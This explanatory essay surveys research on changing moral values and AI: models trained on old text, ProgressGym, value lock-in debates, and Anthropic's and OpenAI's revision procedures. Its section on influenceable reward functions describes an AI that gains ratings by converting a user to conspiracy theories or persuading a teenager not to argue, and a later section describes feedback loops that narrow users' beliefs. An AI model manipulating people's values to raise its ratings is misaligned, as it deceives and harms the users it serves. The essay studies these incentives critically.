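The models did worse at describing change. For this test, each question named both the country and the year of a survey. In ten countries that had moved in a fairly constant direction, including Germany, Brazil and Turkey, Claude's answers typically showed about 45 per cent of the change found in the surveys, and Qwen's about 68 per cent. Over all 36 countries that had changed noticeably, the models captured more of the change, from 61 per cent for Claude to 90 per cent for Qwen, and the shortfalls for Qwen and Gemini were not statistically significant. For the four countries that had hardly changed, every model showed more movement than the surveys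 did.

Most countries moved towards secular and self-expression values in these years, so a model could match the real changes quite well by moving every country the same way. To test whether the models also captured when each country changed, Daryani and colleagues shuffled the periods. For instance, they compared a model's change for 2005 to 2012 with the real change for 2012 to 2017. If a model captured the timing, shuffling should make the match worse. Only Gemini passed this test in every version of the analysis.

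Six countries had reversed direction: India, Indonesia, Japan, Jordan, South Korea and Zimbabwe. Testing four models on each gave 24 chances to reproduce a reversal. The researchers counted a success if a model's path turned sharply at the right survey and covered at least half the distance the country had moved. Only four of the 24 met both criteria. Claude's answers for Zimbabwe turned back at the right time but covered just 19 per cent of the real distance.

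The map's axes only partly match the moral foundations. They draw on obedience, religion and national pride, which are commonly used as rough proxies for authority, purity and loyalty. Tolerance and gender equality are loosely related to fairness, but nothing on the map corresponds closely to care. Even so, researchers who used language models in place of past survey respondents would probably underestimate how much moral attitudes had changed.

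### Models trained only on old text

Some researchers have trained models on much older text. Levine and colleagues trained talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model, on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court cases. They chose that date because of American copyright law. They also trained a "modern twin" with the same design on web text. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) lists smaller models whose training text ends in 1875, 1899, 1900 and 1913.

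Keeping later text out of the training data is hard. Talkie can give some details of the Second World War and the United Nations because the data included documents with wrong dates or modern introductions. Post-training also adds modern influences. Levine and colleagues began with etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and cookbooks. They then used a Claude model to judge talkie's answers, and conversations with another Claude model to improve its style. They acknowledge that this makes its behaviour less true to its period. Example answers strongly shaped opinions in Bhatia and colleagues' study, so the version of talkie without post-training is a safer guide to the old text.

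Classical Chinese texts are even harder to date. In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) first dated books by the earliest dynasty name in their opening lines. This put the works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the sixth-century Liang dynasty. Most of the collection dated from 1644 or earlier, but it also contained twentieth-century material. Liu then sorted the books again and trained a new model on 12,262 that seemed to date from before 1840, though a few later ones remained. Such a model could eventually help with the Chinese test of Henrich's theory about the Church.

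A model does not carry the values of a single year, even if its training text includes nothing written after the cut-off date. *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, found that talkie was only modestly good at writing in the style of a given decade. Talkie's training text covers about a century but probably comes mostly from the later years, when more books were published. If purity was losing moral weight in the nineteenth century, that text would mix older writing that gives it more weight with newer writing that gives it less.

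So far, these models have shown more about past prejudices than about how people weighed moral concerns against each other. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained on Polish text from before 1918. Given a period phrase about "the Jewish question", one model continued with a stock antisemitic figure, a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. Another produced what looked like population statistics, but the numbers were invented and contradictory. A neutral opening led to an ordinary birth notice. These single examples show that the prejudice is in the text, but not how common it was.

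Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, used talkie to study people living today. They turned 12 moral questions from old opinion surveys into unfinished sentences. One was about a married woman who takes a paid job even though her husband can support the household. They asked 240 British and American adults to predict how a model would complete four of the sentences. Half worked with talkie and half with GPT-5.5.

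Beforehand, both groups thought that people 100 years ago had valued kindness and honesty more than people do now. After using talkie, participants lowered their rating of people in the past from 5.49 to 4.66 on a seven-point scale, and the perceived decline disappeared. The GPT-5.5 group lowered theirs only from 5.54 to 5.39. The difference cannot be attributed to the age of the text alone, because the talkie group knew that their model was historical and the two models also differ in size and style.

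The participants may also have drawn the wrong conclusion. They often asked talkie about race, women's rights and homosexuality, topics on which views have changed most. A person in 1930 could have valued kindness as much as people do today while denying it to whole groups. Yakura and colleagues warn that talkie does not show what people in 1930 believed, because only a minority could write and publish, and only some of their work survives.

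They suggest building a series of models with cut-off dates from 1900 to 2000. Researchers could give each model Kirgis's 116 scenarios to see whether the ratings for purity or authority change from one cut-off date to the next. They could already make a first comparison between Talkie and its modern twin, which differ mainly in their training text. As with word counts, they would need to check the results against surveys from the same years.

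## Should an AI system's values be fixed at its training date?

An AI system's values probably shouldn't stay fixed for long, though fixing them for a few years makes little difference. Average moral weightings seem to move by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations a decade, which is small compared with how much people already disagree. Fixed values become a serious problem if a system stays in use for generations, or if it influences the people whose values later systems learn. Developers could instead retrain their systems, try to predict future values, or write down principles along with a way to revise them, though each of these policies can also go wrong.

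### Where the worry comes from

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2004) imagined how Americans of 1800 would have reacted to the America of 2000. Abolitionists might have been glad that slavery had ended, but he thought most of them would have recoiled from interracial marriage and might have wondered whether abolition was a good idea if it led there. They might have vetoed that future if they could. Yudkowsky suspected that people today are in the same position, and that later generations will see some normal practice of ours as a crime. His candidates included keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school.

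In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky ask what would have happened if Archimedes had built a long-lasting AI with a fixed copy of the moral code of ancient Greece, which accepted slavery. Letting its values change at random would not have helped, because most random changes to a moral code are foolish. Neither would trying to perfect Greek ethics. Archimedes would have needed a strategy that worked even though nobody could tell him which of his beliefs were wrong.

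Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, raised a more immediate concern about language models, which they called "value lock". Developers collect training text at one time, but society's views keep changing, so a model may go on repeating older, less inclusive views. For example, coverage of shootings of Black people increased as the Black Lives Matter movement grew, and a model trained on earlier text would have missed this increase. According to Bertelsmann's *On human responsibility in dealing with large language models*, the argument assumed that developers could not retrain large models often. That assumption is out of date, since the leading companies now release new models several times a year.

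The philosopher William MacAskill used "value lock-in" more broadly in his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*. According to Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism*, he means an event that makes one value system, or set of value systems, last for an extremely long time. In passages the economist Robin Hanson quotes in Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, MacAskill argues that a very capable AI could preserve its owners' values indefinitely, because people can copy software exactly and move it to new hardware. He would like humanity to spend centuries, if necessary, debating what a good society is before it does anything irreversible. He accepts that this is paradoxical, since people would have to lock in some institutions, such as free speech, to prevent a more thorough lock-in.

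Hanson replies that longevity does not keep values stable. Companies, cities and nations outlive their members, but their values often change a lot. He also fears that any central power strong enough to protect centuries of debate could impose its own values. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* questions MacAskill's claim that societies are flexible early on and rigid later. It also objects that people who set out to shape humanity's future values have nobody's consent.

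Hanson's first point fits today's AI systems, which companies replace every year or two. To lock in values permanently, someone would have to keep one system's values stable and stop everyone else from building a different system.

### How much difference does a decade make?

The table compares a decade of change with current disagreements. The rate of 0.13 SD is the highest consistent with Zakharin and Bates's age differences if the only source of change is younger generations replacing older ones.

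| Difference | Size | Decades of change at 0.13 SD |
|---|---|---|
| The same population, ten years apart | 0.13 SD | 1 |
| Liberals and conservatives on the binding foundations (assumed) | 0.8 SD | 6 |
| Australia and Pakistan on obedience in children | 0.9 SD | 7 |
| Two people picked at random from one population, on average | 1.1 SD | 9 |
| Egypt and New Zealand on purity | 2.0 SD | 15 |

The political gap is only an illustration, because its size varies between studies. The figure for Australia and Pakistan comes from the shares of people who recently named obedience as important (18 per cent in Australia and 49 per cent in Pakistan), converted like the earlier survey results. The figure for two random people follows from the shape of a bell curve.

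For a system that is a few years old, it matters much more whose values it learned than when it learned them. A model trained in 2026 on Egyptians' answers would suit New Zealanders that year far worse than one trained on New Zealanders' answers from 2006.

Some opinions change faster. In the decades after 1990, a ten-year-old snapshot of American opinion on same-sex relations could have been wrong by half the assumed gap between liberals and conservatives. Small changes also add up. If a trend of 0.13 SD a decade lasted a century, it would move the average by 1.3 SD, more than the typical difference between two people.

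### Four policies and one teenager

| Policy | What developers need to know | How it can fail | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the snapshot | What people value today | The system repeats mistakes that people later recognise | The people who wrote and selected the original text |
| Retrain at intervals | What people value at each date | The system follows bad changes as readily as good ones | The current population, through whoever selects the data |
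| Extrapolate the trend | How values changed, and why | The trend slows or reverses, or leads somewhere bad | Whoever chooses the data and the forecasting method |
| Principles and a revision procedure | Which principles to start with, and whom to consult | The principles reflect their period, and nobody uses the procedure or a small group controls it | Whoever the procedure puts in charge |

Suppose a 16-year-old's parents have forbidden her to see a friend of another religion, and she asks an AI system built in 1925, 1975 or 2025 whether she should obey them.

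If developers keep the snapshot, the 1925 system will probably tell her to obey, since American parents then strongly emphasized obedience, and it will give the same advice in 2025. The 1975 system will probably leave more to her own judgement. One advantage of a fixed snapshot is that nobody can quietly change the advice to suit a government or an advertiser.

If developers retrain the 1925 system every ten years, its advice will gradually come to resemble that of the 1975 and 2025 systems, even if the developers have no theory of moral progress. But retraining on Pakistani opinion between 1997 and 2018 would have made the advice favour obedience more, because more people came to consider it important. Some people would call that a mistake and others a return to good sense, and retraining cannot settle which of them is right. It can also fail to bring a system up to date, since new models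 sometimes learn opinions from older models' answers.

Extrapolation is riskier. A developer in 1975 who extended the trend of the previous fifty years would have expected autonomy to keep gaining importance for parents, but that rise stopped within a few decades. Forecasts also depend on the scale used. A straight line through the falling percentage of Australians who value obedience reaches zero in about 2050, while the same trend measured in standard deviations gives 7 per cent. In Pakistan, where the percentage is rising, both methods predict about 75 per cent. A system that followed these forecasts would prepare Australian teenagers for a world where hardly anyone values obedience, and Pakistani teenagers for one where most people do.

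Under the fourth policy, developers might start from the principles that parents are responsible for a child's safety, that a child's judgement counts for more as she grows up, and that people should not shun others for their religion. The system might then suggest that she find out what worries her parents and ask them to meet her friend. But a developer in 1925 could easily have included the principle that children owe their parents obedience. Someone would later have had to remove it, so the procedure for revising the principles matters at least as much as the initial list. A Prospect review of MacAskill's book favours a similar approach for society as a whole. Society would encourage reason, reflection and empathy, and let different opinions compete, rather than committing to one sexual or religious morality.

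### Extrapolating people's reasoning

Under Yudkowsky's own proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, an AI would instead try to work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in an important sense Fred wants box B.

A reader asked whether this meant looking for trends in the values of past and present people and extending them. Yudkowsky answered that he meant a detailed model of each person's mind. The AI would estimate what that person would think after learning new facts, reflecting for a year, or growing up for another fifty years. In the teenager's case, the speed at which obedience was losing support would not matter. Her father may demand obedience because he believes that friendships across religions always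 end in violence. The AI would estimate whether he would still demand it if he knew how such friendships usually turn out.

The AI would then combine these extrapolated wishes. A strong, consistent wish among 10 per cent of people could outweigh a weak, confused one among 60 per cent. The AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to make it happen. If people's wishes were too unpredictable or contradictory, the AI would stop and leave the decision to its programmers, or shut down.

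Nobody knows how to build such a model of even one person. Another problem is who decides how to combine people's wishes. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* lists the common objection that whoever decides this is really choosing the outcome. Yudkowsky accepted that programmers' choices would have a large effect, and that a selfish majority might vote to exclude everyone else. He considered appointing a "Last Judge", who would review the result and could only approve or stop it. But that would give someone from the present a veto over the future, the same power he had worried about giving to Americans of 1800.

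### Progress, drift or adaptation?

Whether developers should extrapolate a moral trend depends on why it happened. Yudkowsky thinks humanity's moral ideas have improved greatly over the last few thousand years, and MacAskill thinks reason, reflection and empathy are the most important ways to improve them further. If past change was mostly progress of this kind, a system with values slightly ahead of its time might give better advice. But Hanson doubts that expert deliberation has changed values much so far.

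Values may drift at random, as fashions do. If so, later values are no better than earlier ones, and past changes are little help in predicting future ones, so the best forecast is no change. If binding scores move 0.13 SD each decade, up or down at random, after fifty years they will typically be about 0.29 SD from where they started, in an unpredictable direction. A steady trend at the same rate would move them 0.65 SD in a known direction.

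A third possibility is that people adapt their values to their circumstances. Greenfield's account of city life and Henrich's account of kinship are examples. Bostrom and Yudkowsky warn against mistaking everyday moral rules for basic truths, because many rules depend on conditions that people take for granted. For instance, most rich societies let people have as many children as they like and also support children whose parents cannot support them. A society of digital minds that could copy themselves in minutes could not keep both rules. Similarly, strict obedience might make much more sense on a farm where children work near dangerous animals than in a city office.

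If values change mainly because people adapt to their circumstances, developers should forecast those circumstances and infer future values from them. This can produce a very different forecast from extending the past trend. For example, most Americans already live in cities, so any moral change that depends on urbanization has to slow down.

All three processes have probably contributed, and they are hard to separate using survey data. The theory that care and fairness arguments win over more people has predicted opinion with some success, which is evidence against pure drift. But a persuasive argument can still be wrong. Most people who call the abolition of slavery progress think so because slavery was cruel and unjust, and they would still think so if slavery had later returned. Anyone who can judge a trend by such a standard could give the standard to the AI directly. The trend would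 then be useful mainly as a warning that present values may contain mistakes.

### ProgressGym

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) turned the problem of changing values into a set of tests in *ProgressGym*. They collected 38 gigabytes of text written between 1221 and 2022. To represent the people of each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first, they trained two Llama 3 models further on that century's text, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 70 billion. They then taught all 18 models to follow instructions, using examples chosen to show no particular period or moral preference.

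The researchers measured a model's values with 5,104 questions based on moral dilemmas, the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and a questionnaire about worldviews, then reduced the answers to a profile of 19 numbers. They compared profiles using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two profiles have the same proportions. They ran three tests.

- **PG-Follow.** An AI system receives the preferences of each century's model in turn. It scores well if its profile stays close to that model's.
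- **PG-Predict.** The system receives the same information, but scores well if its profile is close to those of later centuries.
- **PG-Coevolve.** The system's answers also become training data for the models that represent people. The score depends on how close those models come to the values of later centuries.

The researchers compared systems that only learned each century's preferences with systems that also extrapolated them. The table gives scores for direct preference optimization, with each century's training building on the last. Higher scores are better, and scores are comparable only within a column.

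| Method | PG-Follow | PG-Predict | PG-Coevolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following | 7.03 | 31.7 | 36.7 |
| First-order extrapolation | 6.95 | 31.3 | 36.5 |
| Second-order extrapolation | 6.68 | 30.1 | 39.0 |

Following did best even on the prediction test, where extrapolation should have had the advantage. Second-order extrapolation did best on the third test, but following scored almost as well there (38.6) with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which first trains a separate model to predict people's preferences. Second-order extrapolation did best on the other two tests with that method, but the scores were erratic, ranging from 0.6 to 6.8 on PG-Follow.

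Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory. They were surprised that first-order extrapolation always lost to one of the other methods, and took this as a sign that moral progress is complicated. Their formula may offer a simpler explanation. It sets the difference between the predicted preferences and the latest ones to zero, so first-order extrapolation would repeat the latest preferences, as following does. If their code matches the formula, any gap between these two methods is noise.

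The models are also doubtful substitutes for historical people. Llama 3 had already learned from a huge amount of modern text, and Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their models reflect historical trends only to a limited extent. Almost all the documents are in English. Legal documents make up about two-thirds of the text by length, so a change in the mix of document types could look like a change in values. Nine centuries provide only eight changes from one century to the next to learn from.

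The researchers say they don't assume moral progress has a particular direction. But two of the tests give higher scores to systems whose values are closer to those people held in later centuries, whatever those values were. If a society had become crueller, a system that predicted its cruelty would score well.

### Systems that change the values they follow

An AI system that talks to millions of people can change their values as well as observe them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses the incentives this creates.

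In one of their examples, an AI system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob hates the theories at first and rates them at −100, but seeing them turns him into a believer who rates each further one at +100. His ratings total −100 after one step, zero after two and +100 after three. A system that maximises Bob's ratings as he gives them therefore has a reason to convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

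Sticking to Bob's original values does not reliably solve the problem. If he believes conspiracy theories at the start, the system will keep showing them to him and will try to convert him again if he loses interest. Retraining it on his current views may not help, because if he still believes the theories, he will ask for more of them.

An AI adviser to families could face a similar incentive if its developer trained it on satisfaction ratings from parents and teenagers. Helping a family negotiate is slow and leaves people annoyed for a while. Persuading the daughter that good children never argue might produce better ratings from everyone, including her.

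Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of what a system should aim for when preferences change, and find a flaw in each. A system that relies on people's final judgement has an incentive to manipulate that judgement. One that considers only the immediate future may still choose clickbait, which pleases people now but loses their trust later. The researchers propose that a system act only in ways that every version of the person would like at least as much as having no AI. That prevents the worst outcomes, but when the versions disagree strongly, the system may be unable to do anything. Coherent extrapolated volition is one of a group of approaches that treat one set of values as correct but don't settle how to choose that set.

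These mathematical examples show that "follow people's values as they change" is an incomplete instruction, but they do not show how often current systems manipulate anyone. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic because, even without a theory of how to do it, people manage to help friends whose wishes change.

### The Lock-in Hypothesis

A system could also narrow people's values without any incentive to do so. Tianyi Qiu, who led the work on ProgressGym, and other researchers proposed that models learn beliefs from people, repeat those beliefs to them, and then learn them again in a stronger form. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes this loop mathematically.

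In their model, a group of users and one AI try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each user makes noisy observations and tells the AI what they believe and how confident they are. The AI combines these beliefs and reports the result to everyone. Users treat the report as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they said themselves. If there are *n* users, the AI gives each user's belief a weight of λ₁, and users give the AI's belief a weight of λ₂, the group ends up confident in a false answer when

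*n* × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1.

If the product is 0.9, the group's evidence comes back at 90 per cent of its original strength, then 81 per cent, and so on, so new observations eventually lead everyone to the right answer. If it is 1.1, the evidence comes back stronger each time, and early errors grow faster than new observations can correct them. With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough to push the product above 1.

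That low threshold depends on the AI adding up users' confidence. If it instead averaged their beliefs and treated the result as one person's opinion, λ₁ would be 1/*n* and the product would equal λ₂, so lock-in would require users to trust the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues accept that people tend to give each member of a group less weight as the group grows. Their model also assumes that there is a true answer, which is disputed for moral weightings. Even without one, a group could still become overconfident in its initial beliefs.

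They also ran simulations in which 100 copies of a language model, each playing a person, repeatedly consulted an "authority" that summarised their opinions. On all four topics, including whether population decline is good, the group converged on a view near one end of the scale. But the researchers told these simulated people to trust the authority, and real people differ far more than copies of one model do.

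The evidence from real users comes from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers measured the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages. Over the year, variety fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three changes of model version that the researchers could test. When they followed the most active 1 per cent of users, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after version changes, but only two results were statistically significant.

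Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they do not know why the drops occurred. A new version may attract different tasks or handle sensitive questions differently, which could change what people write about. People's messages could also become less varied even if their values do not. For example, a thousand people might all ask about abortion one month and still disagree about it as much as before. A better test would randomly assign people to different models for months and survey their values before and after.

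### What developers say about revision

The published guidelines of Anthropic and OpenAI come closest to the fourth policy, principles with a procedure for revision. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values that Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, and the company uses it in training. It uses "good values" to mean genuine care combined with the practical wisdom to apply it, rather than a fixed set of "correct" values. Askell and colleagues expect parts of the document to look "deeply wrong in retrospect" and intend to revise it as their understanding improves.

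The constitution also asks Claude, for now, to prioritize not undermining human oversight over its broader ethical principles. The stated reason is that training is imperfect, so a model could have mistaken values that nobody intended, and people need to be able to find and correct them. Such oversight would have let Archimedes' successors remove the acceptance of slavery from his AI, but it would not have helped the people enslaved in his own time, because the overseers would have been Greeks who shared his views.

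OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, first published in 2024. *Our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes it as an evolving document that covers background values and explicit rules. The company changes individual parts as it learns from public feedback and how people use its models.

In both cases the developer has the last word. Rozenshtein (2026), in *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind*, points out that the constitution makes Anthropic's "legitimate decision-making processes" the final authority, followed by the businesses that use Claude and then individual users. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, would like a firmer commitment about amendments. He suggests that, at a minimum, Anthropic should always consult Amanda Askell, one of the constitution's lead authors, and the latest version of Claude Opus, and say so publicly if it overrules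 either of them.

That would make changes more visible, but both of those he names are inside the company. A procedure meant to correct the blind spots of one period or group would also need people from outside it, such as critics from other countries, age groups and religions.

Mowshowitz also expects Anthropic to find it hard to abandon the constitution, because the document and discussion of it will spread through later models' training text. A future Claude could therefore learn the 2026 version from the web even after Anthropic had replaced it.
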